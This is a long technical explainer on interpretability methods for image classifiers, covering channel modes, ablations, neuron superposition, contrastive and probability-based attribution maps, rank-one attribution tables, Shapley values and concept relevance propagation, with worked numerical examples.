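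Training makes the rebuilt totals as close as possible to the real ones, while a threshold sets weak strengths in *z* to zero. The list has three times as many modes as the layer has channels, but each photograph uses only a few of them. On average across the layers, the modes accounted for 85% of the variation in the contributions.

The autoencoder never received the photographs' class labels, but many of its modes matched classes. For each mode and class, the team calculated the correlation between the mode's strength and whether a photograph belonged to the class. These correlations were higher than those for individual channels. They were also higher than those for modes found in the activations, particularly in the middle layers.

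The comparison with activations is biased towards contributions, however. The target was the highest class score, so for a photograph of a panda that the network recognises, the contributions already include the gradient for "panda". The activations include no such information. The match between modes and classes is therefore partly a result of this choice of target, and the more convincing evidence comes from changing the network.

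### Removing and keeping groups of channels

The team found the modes that best matched a class and selected the channels with the largest weights in those modes. In the *ablation* test, it removed those channels from the network. In the *preservation* test, it kept them and removed the rest of the layer.

Removing about 2% of a layer's channels (about 20 in a layer with 1,024) greatly reduced the network's accuracy on pictures of black widows but hardly affected other classes. With only those channels kept, the network could still label black widows correctly but not other things.

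The team repeated the tests across the 1,000 classes. Modes found in the contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes found in the activations, and eliminating a class required removing fewer channels. The ablations became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

The approach also worked for dogs, a broader category. The team combined all the modes whose correlation with dog pictures was above 0.2 and removed their main channels from one of the later layers. The network could no longer classify dogs, but its accuracy on other pictures was largely unchanged.

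Ablation is strong evidence that the selected channels matter to the class, because it changes the network instead of only comparing attributions. The preservation test is harder to interpret, because a network that labelled every picture a black widow would also be right about all the black widows and wrong about everything else. Accuracy by class can't distinguish such a network from one that still recognises black widows, so the test should also count how often the reduced network labels other pictures as black widows.

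Both tests remove whole channels, so they can't show where in a picture the channels did their work.

### What CODEC loses by summing first

CODEC sums each channel's contributions over positions before it looks for groups, so its modes contain channels that contribute on the same photographs, whether or not they do so at the same positions. If dogs often appear on lawns, and grass supports the network's answer, an ear channel and a grass channel could fall into one mode. The mode would show that the two channels act together, but not that one contributes on the dog and the other on the background.

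The ranking can also hide a channel's positive contributions when negative ones cancel them. The formula in the paper's supplement adds up each channel first and then sets negative totals to zero, since the team searched for modes only in the positive contributions. A channel with contributions of 7 and −8 has a total of −1, which is set to zero even if the 7 was the largest positive contribution in the layer. Splitting the contributions by sign before adding them would keep the 7, and the team describes doing this in its experiment on vision transformers.

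To recover the places where a mode acts, the team returns to the individual units and traces the effect of pixels through the mode's main channels. For pixel *i* with value *x*, the map is:

map(i) = xᵢ × Σₖ Σₚ ∂S/∂aₖ(p) × ∂aₖ(p)/∂xᵢ

The first sum is over the selected channels, and the second is over their positions. The first gradient measures how a unit affects the score, and the second measures how the pixel affects that unit. Their product is the pixel's effect on the score through that unit alone.

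The team made such maps for two modes in layer 7 that often contributed to the class "violin". The maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, and the same mode responded to similar features in pictures of other classes. This suggests that a mode can represent a reusable part instead of a whole class. However, the evidence is a handful of examples, and the team kept only the positive values, smoothed the maps and increased their contrast before displaying them.

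Summing over positions worked less well in a vision transformer. The team treated each token as a position and each number in the token's vector as a channel. Contributions were again sparser than activations, but ablation was less selective than in ResNet-50. The team cautions that a transformer may not organise its computation in a way that makes a sum over tokens meaningful.

The transformer results also show why contributions are worth calculating. Modes found in the activations matched the classes better, but removing modes found in the contributions damaged the chosen class more selectively. In the deeper half of the network, removing activation modes from the tokens' own vectors even hurt other classes more than the chosen one. A channel can be strongly active whenever a class appears and still lower that class's score. The tests used small samples, with 10 classes and 10 pictures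 per class in each of six trials, but they are clear evidence against ranking channels by activation.

### Does a channel have one meaning?

A ranking of channels is useful only if each channel is labelled correctly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that many of GoogLeNet's detectors seemed to match recognisable ideas. To check this, Olah and colleagues looked at photographs that activated a detector to different degrees and generated several different pictures for it. They also found detectors without a clear meaning, including some that responded to unrelated things such as cats and cars.

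They suggested showing several pictures for such a channel, or replacing the channels with combinations that have clearer meanings. They also argued that a detector can be useful even if it makes mistakes, and that the mistakes can be interesting. This is reasonable for an ear detector that sometimes responds to a blanket. It is less reassuring for a channel that responds to both cats and cars, because a single picture of a cat would mislead the reader whenever the channel responded to a car.

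Such mixtures changed how researchers studied networks. Anthropic (2023), an AI company, used GoogLeNet's cat-and-car detector as an example when it argued that single neurons aren't a natural unit for human understanding. (Researchers often call a channel in a convolutional network a neuron.) The usual explanation for the mixtures is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons. If the combinations are arbitrary, no short label can describe what one neuron does. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) still gives superposition as a reason that explanations of single neurons can fail.

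CODEC found that modes match classes better than single channels do, but this doesn't show that the channels have mixed meanings. A channel for fur could have one clear meaning and contribute to a hundred breeds of dog, so its correlation with any one breed would be low.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the evidence for superposition in GoogLeNet. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

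Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a lack of room forced unrelated concepts together, the smaller networks should instead have had more neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata concludes that faults in the architecture and weak tools for studying neurons had made the late layers look incoherent.

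The cat-and-car detector may have a simpler explanation too. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the detector responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the channel has one meaning, but "cat" and "car" are both wrong labels for it. A ranking that showed it as a cat's face would be as misleading as before, so even a coherent channel needs a good label.

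These results are the most direct evidence that channels in an image classifier can have single meanings, but they come from a retrained network. Anyone ranking the channels of the original GoogLeNet still has to deal with its messy late layers. Cammarata reports that retraining the original architecture produces messy late layers again, although the least clear neurons seem to spread into related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

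The results are also somewhat at odds with those of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, whose participants found newer networks no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Predicting which photograph will excite a channel is a stricter test than judging that a neuron looks interpretable. Giving participants that task with the retrained GoogLeNet would show whether its neurons are also easier to predict.

### Evidence from language models

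The other recent findings come from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

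Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied another Qwen language model. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated meanings. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, as people's predictions did in Zimmermann's tests of image networks.

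In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic separated what activates a neuron from what it adds to the output. They found that neurons in language models contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. It supported the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper.

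Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone trying to understand a larger model may therefore have more neurons to interpret, though this doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job.

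Shone and Dunlap's distinction helps in reading a ranking of image channels, because a channel attribution measures what a channel contributed in one photograph, not everything that can activate it. A channel that responds to both cats and cars may rank highly for "sports car" in a photograph that contains a car and no cat. To check whether its contributions lie on the front of the car, the reader would need the attributions at each position.

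## What does explaining one output class at a time hide?

Each attribution table explains only one class, because it is computed from the gradients of that class's score. In a map for the Labrador class, evidence that supports every kind of retriever therefore looks like evidence for Labradors in particular.

### Evidence that two breeds share

Suppose a layer has two positions, one at a dog's face and one at its short coat, which contribute to two class scores as follows:

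| | Face | Coat | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Golden retriever | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Labrador map is brightest at the face. But the face adds 8 to both scores, so the Labrador's lead of 2 comes entirely from the coat.

A second map for "golden retriever" doesn't solve the problem, because it is also brightest at the face. After the usual rescaling for display, the values in the Labrador map become 1 and 0.38, and those in the golden retriever map become 1 and 0.13. A reader can no longer work out the difference between the original contributions.

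It is better to explain the difference between the two scores. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so with activation times gradient, subtracting one table from the other gives this explanation. The same is true of integrated gradients if both tables use the same baseline and path. The subtraction has to come before any rescaling and before a ReLU removes the negative totals.

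Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, applied this idea near the output of a ResNet-50. They scored ten concepts (recurring combinations of channels) extracted from pictures of beagles. One concept was important to the beagle score but did little to separate beagles from English foxhounds, which the network often confuses with beagles. Another concept favoured the foxhound, which a ranking for "beagle" alone did not show.

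Taking the difference between two scores hides whether part of an image contributed equally to both or not at all. The face gets a zero because 8 − 8 = 0, but a patch of empty background that contributed to neither breed would also get a zero. Visser and colleagues therefore show each concept's effect on both scores alongside the difference. For beagles and foxhounds, several concepts had large effects that partly cancelled. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts raised the beagle score while hardly affecting the ridgeback score.

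They also removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes, which changed the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over removing the concepts that mattered most to a single class was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. Ten concepts can't reproduce all the activations, so they trust the ranks and signs more than the exact sizes.

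### From the class score to the probability

Subtracting one class requires choosing a rival. Explaining the class probability instead of the class score brings in all the other classes at once. The softmax formula for the probability of class *t* is:

pₜ = e^Sₜ / Σₛ e^Sₛ

Taking logarithms makes the gradient easier to find:

log pₜ = Sₜ − log Σₛ e^Sₛ

The gradient of the first term is the class's own gradient, ∂Sₜ/∂a. The gradient of the second term is the sum of e^Sₛ × ∂Sₛ/∂a over all classes, divided by the sum of e^Sₛ. This is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Since the gradient of log pₜ is the gradient of pₜ divided by pₜ, the result is:

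∂pₜ/∂a = pₜ × (∂Sₜ/∂a − Σₛ pₛ × ∂Sₛ/∂a)

If the two retrievers are the only classes, scores of 11 and 9 give probabilities of 88% and 12%. The face contributes 8 to both scores, so its probability-weighted average contribution is also 8 and its attribution is zero. The coat's weighted average is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76. Subtracting this from 3 and multiplying by 0.88 gives the coat an attribution of 0.21, so the map now highlights only the coat.

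The weighted average includes class *t* itself. Separating it from the others gives an equivalent formula:

∂pₜ/∂a = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × (∂Sₜ/∂a − Σₛ αₛ × ∂Sₛ/∂a)

The sum now runs over the other classes only, and αₛ = pₛ/(1 − pₜ) is class s's share of the remaining probability. The factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) is the same for every unit, so it disappears when software rescales the map. Before rescaling, it makes the values very small when the network is nearly certain, since the factor is only about 0.0001 at pₜ = 99.99%.

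*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposed subtracting the other classes with these weights and proved that, for gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the probability. With integrated gradients, the match generally isn't exact because the probabilities, and so the weights, change between the baseline and the picture.

One argument for explaining a contrast between classes comes from classifiers with only two classes. Such a network can have a single output, which is high for one class and low for the other, or a score for each class. The single output does the same job as the difference between the two scores, so explaining it already compares the classes. Explaining just one of the two scores doesn't, so the two explanations aren't interchangeable, even when the decision is the same.

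### Adding the same amount to every score

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding 5 to all 1,000 scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by e⁵, which leaves the probability unchanged. The amount added can vary between images, as long as it is the same for every class within an image.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this fact to manipulate Grad-CAM maps. They took a trained VGG-19, summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, and added 10 times that sum to every class score. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, but its Grad-CAM maps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all highlighted the top-left corner. Maps computed from the probabilities instead of the class scores didn't change.

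The misleading maps are in a sense correct, because the corner does raise the soccer-ball score in the altered network, but it has no influence on the decision. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, since the training error depends on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas think something similar could arise by accident in ordinary training, but they altered their network deliberately, so their demonstration doesn't show how often that happens.

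### Which other classes to subtract

Researchers had already tried two simpler contrasts. The *mean contrast* subtracts the average attribution over all the other classes, and the *max contrast* subtracts only the attribution to the most probable other class. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 50% to Labrador, 30% to golden retriever and 20% to beagle, and the dog's ear contributes 4, 3 and 8 to their scores. The other 997 classes have negligible probabilities, and the ear contributes nothing to their scores.

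| Contrast for "Labrador" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 4 − (3 + 8)/999 | 3.99 |
| Max | 4 − 3 | 1 |
| Weighted by probability | 4 − (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8) | −1 |

The mean contrast changes almost nothing because 997 of the classes it averages over are irrelevant. The max contrast still counts the ear as evidence for the Labrador because it leaves out the beagle. Only the weighted contrast shows that slightly strengthening the ear would lower the Labrador's probability.

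Wang and Wang found the same pattern in real networks. On images of 200 bird species, Grad-CAM maps with the mean contrast looked almost the same as ordinary ones. With the max contrast, the maps for the top two species were exact opposites, because each species was compared with the other. In one picture, the bird's head supported both the most likely species, a groove-billed ani, and the third most likely, a shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more. The max contrast didn't show this because it compared the ani only with the second most likely species.

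### Blurring what the map says doesn't matter

To test the maps, Wang and Wang blurred parts of bird pictures and reran a VGG-16 on them. They used pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two species, they blurred everything except the regions with positive attributions, then everything except those with negative ones. If a map separates the two species, the chosen species' share of their combined probability should rise when only the positive regions are sharp and fall when only the negative ones are.

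In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that marking a larger region gave neither an advantage. The table gives the results for the second most likely species, using Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. Before blurring, that species' share was 29% in both studies.

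| Study and target of the map | Only positive regions sharp | Only negative regions sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang, class score | 41% | 42% |
| Wang and Wang, probability | 78% | 14% |
| Eriksson and colleagues, class score | 46% | 40% |
| Eriksson and colleagues, probability | 76% | 20% |

The ordinary maps were nearly useless for telling the two species apart. In the original study, regions marked as evidence against the second species raised its share as much as regions marked as evidence for it. Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't cause this failure, because activation times gradient, which keeps a separate gradient at every position, had the same problem. Its maps gave 45% and 42% when made from the class score, and 75% and 18% when made from the probability.

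Eriksson and colleagues object that this outcome is expected, because the test measures probabilities and one set of maps explains probabilities. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a comparison of methods, but the results still show how badly a class-score map can mislead someone who uses it to find out why one species scored higher than another.

### What failed to reproduce

In the reproduction, both kinds of heatmap had much larger negative areas than in the original paper. The original paper had stated that ordinary maps are mostly positive, but the ordinary Grad-CAM map was mostly negative in every picture that Eriksson and colleagues displayed. They suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its procedure in enough detail to check.

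They also found mistakes in another of the paper's experiments, which changed every pixel slightly in the direction given by an explanation. The published formula for limiting the changes was wrong, and the original authors told them that the real limit was three times the published one. After they corrected both, the main result held. Following the gradients of the class score mostly raised the score, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the network's accuracy.

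The contrast also has less effect when one class dominates. For bird pictures whose second species had a probability below 10%, the first species' share averaged 98.5%. Keeping only the positive regions left that share at 98.1% with the ordinary map and 97.9% with the contrastive one, so the two maps were equally good for finding those regions. Keeping only the negative regions lowered it to 44% and 35%, respectively. The contrast probably has less effect here because the remaining probability is spread over many species whose attributions largely cancel when averaged, leaving little to subtract.

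### Testing whether the maps differ between classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how often maps fail to distinguish between classes. For each picture, they made one map for the network's highest-scoring class and one for its second-highest, then calculated how much the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. A method passed if the overlap on the typical picture was below half by a statistically significant margin. They ran the test on four networks, using only the pictures each network classified correctly out of an initial 1,000 from ImageNet.

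| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

CASE is the team's own method. The other methods all passed on DenseNet when the team used the network's last convolution, but only CASE and Score-CAM passed when it used the final normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to unusually selective features in the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. A simpler explanation may be that a map of the last convolution covers only a small part of the evidence. That layer has 32 channels, and the final classifier also receives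 1,888 from earlier in the network, so the maps for two classes could differ even if most of the evidence is the same.

Failing the test doesn't always mean a method is wrong, either. The correct maps for the two retrievers both peak at the face, because the network used the face for both. A bad method can also pass easily, since two random maps would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels. The test is good at showing that a map doesn't explain why the network favors one class over another, but it can't show that a map explains this correctly.

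### Removing the shared part of the gradient

CASE picks the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average:

g′ = g − (g · c / c · c) × c

Here *g* is the target's gradient, *c* is the average gradient of the confused classes, and the dots again stand for summed products. CASE multiplies the remaining gradient by the activations, sums over the channels and replaces negative totals with zero.

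In the retriever example, suppose each position has one unit with an activation of 1, so that the gradients equal the contributions. At the face and coat, the gradient *g* for "Labrador" is (8, 3) and the gradient *c* for "golden retriever" is (8, 1). The dot product of *g* and *c* is 67, and that of *c* with itself is 65, so CASE subtracts 67/65, or about 1.03, times *c* from *g*. This leaves −0.25 at the face and 1.97 at the coat, and the ReLU sets the face to 0. The result is close to that of subtracting *c* from *g* directly, which gives 0 at the face and 2 at the coat.

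For "golden retriever", CASE subtracts 67/73, or 0.92, times the Labrador's gradient, leaving 0.66 at the face and −1.75 at the coat. After the ReLU, the map highlights only the face, as if the face favored the golden retriever over the Labrador, when it supports both equally. This happens because CASE subtracts whatever multiple of the rival's gradient removes the shared direction, whereas the difference between the two scores always subtracts that gradient exactly once.

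This also gives CASE an advantage in the overlap test. When two classes have similar gradients and each is the other's only contrast class, the two leftover gradients always point partly in opposite directions. Averaging three confused classes weakens the effect, but low overlap still comes partly from the formula, so it is not independent evidence that CASE found the right regions.

The team's second test removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On ResNet, it fell by 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due to chance. On ConvNeXt, it fell by 20.5 points with CASE, clearly more than with LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM (about 17 each). On VGG, it fell by 13.2 points with CASE, less than with LayerCAM (15.4) and Score-CAM (14.7). According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG,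 but the paper's table lists a fall of only 10.2 points for Grad-CAM++.

The pixels CASE highlights seem to matter about as much to the prediction as those highlighted by ordinary methods. Neither test measures what CASE is for. A more direct test would remove the highlighted pixels and measure how much the difference between the two class scores changes.

### Subtracting the average over all classes

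Kim and colleagues trace each position back to its pixels and weight it by a mean contrast. They calculate the position's Grad-CAM value for every class, subtract the average over the classes and set negative results to zero. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the subtraction turned the dog into evidence against "cat", and setting negative results to zero then removed the dog from the cat's map.

On 752 photographs with outlined objects, these two steps together raised the share of the map that fell on the object from 49% to 56% for VGG-16 and from 51% to 58% for ResNet-50. Subtraction alone lowered it to 40% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. The measure of the map's faithfulness to the class score hardly changed with both steps, rising from 0.068 to 0.069 for VGG-16 and from 0.075 to 0.082 for ResNet-50.

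This contrast removes evidence that supports nearly every class, such as a position with strong activations in channels that all classes use. It barely reduces evidence shared by a few similar classes. If the dog's face contributes 8 to each of two retrievers and nothing to the other 998 classes, the average over all 1,000 classes is only 0.016, so the face stays bright on both retrievers' maps.

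### Showing 1,000 classes at once

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead keeps every class in its display of positions. Each position's colour is a compressed version of its attributions to all 1,000 classes, and pointing at the position shows a legend of the classes it supports most.

The legend would make the problem with the face obvious, because it would list both retrievers at the top with equal values. The colours can show that a photograph contains evidence for two unrelated classes, such as a dog and a tennis ball, without anyone choosing them beforehand.

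The colours lose most of the detail, however. A grid of 14 by 14 positions has 196,000 attributions to the 1,000 classes, while a colour holds at most three numbers, which leaves 588. A compression method normally keeps the largest patterns, and the evidence that separates two similar classes is usually a small one. If one had to describe each position in the retriever example by a single number, the choice with the smallest squared error would rebuild the contributions like this:

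| | Face | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever, true | 8 | 3 |
| Golden retriever, true | 8 | 1 |
| Labrador retriever, rebuilt | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Golden retriever, rebuilt | 7.8 | 2.0 |

The rebuilt numbers keep 98.6% of the total squared size of the originals, but judging by them, the face now appears to have done more than the coat to separate the breeds. Three numbers per position would be enough for two classes, but the same thing can happen with 1,000 classes.

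A colour also has no fixed meaning. If the software computes the compression separately for each photograph, green may stand for dogs in one and furniture in the next. The reader has to point at positions one at a time to find out what each colour means.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also has a simpler display that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". It shows individual channels as synthetic pictures, with their net evidence for the two classes. This keeps the small differences that a colour would lose, but it requires choosing the two classes in advance.

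### When to use one class and when to use a contrast

A map of one class score is right for finding where the evidence for an object lies, regardless of the other classes. Wang and Wang found that such maps locate objects better than maps made from the class probability. A single-class map is also right for a network that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label. Many medical classifiers work this way, since a chest scan can show two diseases at once and evidence for one need not count against the other.

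A contrast is better for explaining a choice between classes, particularly a mistake or a close decision. If several classes are plausible, a contrast based on the probability gives each a suitable weight. For a confident mistake, subtracting the correct class directly is better. If the network gives the wrong breed 98.5% and the correct one 0.1%, the correct breed accounts for only 7% of what the probability-based contrast subtracts, even though it is the one the reader wants to know about.

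*DiffCAM* (2025) compares a picture with a chosen group of other pictures instead of with a class. The group can even come from the same class as the picture, which could help to explain why one Labrador is harder for the network to recognise than the rest.

Anyone who makes a contrastive map should name the alternative class, because the explanation depends on it. In the example, the coat is the reason the classifier chooses Labrador over golden retriever. If the alternative is tiger cat, and neither position contributed to the tiger cat score, the difference is 8 at the face and 3 at the coat, so the face is again the main reason.

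## Can positions and channels be shown together without too much to read?

At layer 4d of GoogLeNet, the attribution table for one class in one photograph has 196 rows and 528 columns, or 103,488 cells. Reading one cell per second would take almost 29 hours.

The heatmap and the channel ranking are short enough to read, but together they leave 102,765 of those cells undetermined. No summary of a few hundred numbers could describe every possible table. A shorter display can still work if real tables have regular patterns, such as channels that always contribute together, or if readers can choose which part to look at.

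### The long tail of small contributions

The simplest shortcut is to list the ten channels that contribute most, but the many small contributions it omits can add up to more than the ones it shows. If ten channels contribute 0.5 each to a class score and the other 518 contribute 0.02 each, the top ten add up to 5 and the rest to 10.4, so the list leaves out two-thirds of the total.

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022), Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues measured this long tail in four networks. U-Net and DeepLabV3+ outline objects, while YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 draw boxes around them. For each network, they measured the share of channels needed to account for 80% of the attribution. They compared three relevance propagation rules with gradients and with plain activations.

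| Network | Relevance propagation | Gradient | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 22–27% | 33% | 61% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 34–43% | 43% | 63% |
| YOLOv5 | 35–53% | 37% | 68% |
| YOLOv6 | 18–23% | 27% | 44% |

If the shares for relevance propagation also held at layer 4d, covering 80% of the attribution would take between 94 and 280 channels. This is only a rough guide, because none of the four networks is an image classifier. The tail is probably shorter in a classifier's late layers, since Melander and colleagues found that contributions become sparser with depth.

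A top-ten list can also miss a large contribution that is split among several channels. GoogLeNet has more than one floppy-ear channel. If five of them contributed 0.4 each, together they would add 2 to the score, but each would rank below a grass channel that contributed 0.5. Listing individual units instead of channels makes this worse, because a channel that contributes a little at each of 50 positions becomes 50 small entries.

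### Does one channel profile fit every position?

If a layer's attribution table were rank-one, each cell would equal its row sum times its column sum, divided by the grand total. The heatmap and the ranking would then contain all the information in the table, so a joint display would be unnecessary.

In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) tested whether a rank-one table is good enough. Their channels are bands of the input picture, such as red or near-infrared light, rather than detectors in a hidden layer. One of their examples is a painted bunting, which has a blue head, green back and red belly. A rank-one table would have to give all three parts the same mix of colours.

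Their method divides the picture into a grid. For each cell, it replaces all the cell's bands with a baseline, leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and then restores the bands one at a time. A band's attribution is its *Shapley value*, the average amount that restoring it adds to the class score over all possible orders of restoring the bands.

Suppose a cell of a satellite picture has two bands, red and near-infrared. The class score is 10 with both at the baseline, 11 with only red restored, 14 with only near-infrared restored, and 18 with both restored. Red adds 1 if it is restored first and 4 if it is restored second, so its attribution is the average, 2.5. Near-infrared adds 4 or 7, so its attribution is 5.5. The two attributions sum to 8, which is how much the score would fall if the whole cell were returned to the baseline.

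The researchers applied this to a classifier of 200 bird species, a classifier of ten kinds of land cover, and a network that outlines burnt land. To test a table, they blanked its entries in order, starting with the largest attribution, and averaged the score across the steps. A lower average is better because it means the important entries were blanked early. They then replaced the table with the closest rank-one table and repeated the test.

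| Baseline and table | Birds (3 bands) | Land cover (13 bands) | Burnt land (6 bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each band, full table | 0.0088 | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Average of each band, rank-one | 0.0104 | 0.168 | 0.166 |
| Zero, full table | 0.0063 | 0.076 | 0.120 |
| Zero, rank-one | 0.0072 | 0.085 | 0.118 |

The full table did better in five of the six comparisons, and Ma and colleagues conclude that a heatmap multiplied by one channel profile can't replace it. The results seem to support a weaker conclusion, because reducing the table to rank one made the scores at most 20% worse, and the reduced table still beat the full tables from every other method in the comparison, including integrated gradients. So the choice of attribution method mattered more than whether the table was full or rank-one.

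The test's scores also show some unexplained variation. As a control, the researchers multiplied a heatmap from RISE, which runs the network on randomly masked pictures, by a single list of band scores. The resulting table is already rank-one, so replacing it with the closest rank-one table should not change its score. But the score moved from 0.213 to 0.197 for land cover and, with the zero baseline, from 0.197 to 0.223 for burnt land. These shifts are about as large as the losses the test was meant to detect.

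A single profile probably fits a hidden layer with hundreds of different detectors much less well than it fits a picture with a few colour bands. In the networks that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues studied, the closest rank-one table accounted for only about a third of the total squared size of a hidden layer's gradients.

The formula could be applied to a hidden layer, but it would take many runs of the network. With three bands, the researchers could try all eight combinations in each of 256 cells, which took 2,048 runs per picture. With more bands, they sampled ten random orders per cell. At layer 4d, sampling ten orders for each of the 196 positions, with up to 529 runs per order, would take up to about a million runs of the upper part of the network.

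### Two totals that can't both be exact

In this method, the attributions at each position add up to how much the score falls when that position is blanked. Ma and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this and also guarantee that the whole table adds up to the score measured from the baseline.

Their counterexample has two positions with one channel each, and a score that is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Blanking either position lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each must have a total of 1. The table then adds up to 2, but the score is only 1. The conflict is between the position totals and the grand total, so it arises however a method divides the credit among channels, and an ordinary heatmap has it too. The conflict disappears when the score is a weighted sum of the units, as it is at GoogLeNet's last grid.

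An older method, the *Owen value*, keeps the grand total exact instead. It averages each position's contribution over cases where different sets of other positions are present. In the counterexample, a position adds 0 when the other is absent and 1 when it is present, so each gets one half. Estimating Owen values for the burnt-land network took up to 76,800 runs per picture, compared with 4,480 for the new method, and the results were worse on every measure. However, several of those measures blank parts of a complete picture, which favours the new method because it is designed around the same operation.

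One could also ignore positions and restore all the units of a layer in random order. This keeps the grand total exact, but a position's total then depends on how its channels interact. Suppose a dog's head has an ear unit and a fur unit, and a ball elsewhere has one unit. If the score is 1 only when all three units are present, each gets a third and the head gets two-thirds. If the score is 1 only when the ball unit and at least one head unit are present, the head gets one-third. Yet blanking or restoring the whole head has the same effect in both cases. So summing accurate unit attributions doesn't necessarily give the attribution one would want for the position.

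### One heatmap per channel

Another approach is to leave the table as it is and let the reader look at one column at a time. *Concept relevance propagation*, which Achtibat and colleagues developed, does this by changing one step of layer-wise relevance propagation. It pauses at a hidden layer, sets the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero, and then continues down to the pixels:

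relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × (i's share of the input to k) if k is in the chosen channel, and 0 otherwise

The result is a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the class through that channel. At the pause, the remaining relevance is the channel's column of the attribution table. Choosing channels in two layers keeps only the relevance that passed through both.

The heatmaps for all the channels add up to the ordinary heatmap, because each step only divides relevance and adds it up. If a pixel's value is 3 in the ear channel's heatmap, −2 in the fur channel's and 0 in the rest, its value in the ordinary heatmap is 1. The pixel values in one channel's heatmap add up to that channel's total contribution.

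Separating the channels gave more detail about the northern flicker. Two channels, which the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes", contributed at the head, two "dots" channels on the torso, and one channel for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture was the most important feature, although the ordinary heatmap draws attention to the head.

This can happen because a heatmap shows contribution per pixel. Suppose an eye channel contributes 3, spread over 100 pixels, and a fur channel contributes 12, spread over 4,000. The eye's pixels are ten times as bright as the fur's, although the eye's total contribution is a quarter of the fur's. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar case in a picture of a dog, where the fur mattered more than the eye but was harder to see in the heatmap.

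To work out what each channel detects, they collected photographs in which the channel had contributed strongly to a class and cropped them to the part that mattered. The crops for "red spot" were all red, and those for "black eyes" showed only black or brown eyes. This suggests that the network used colour, though changing the colour of the stripe in the photograph would be a better test.

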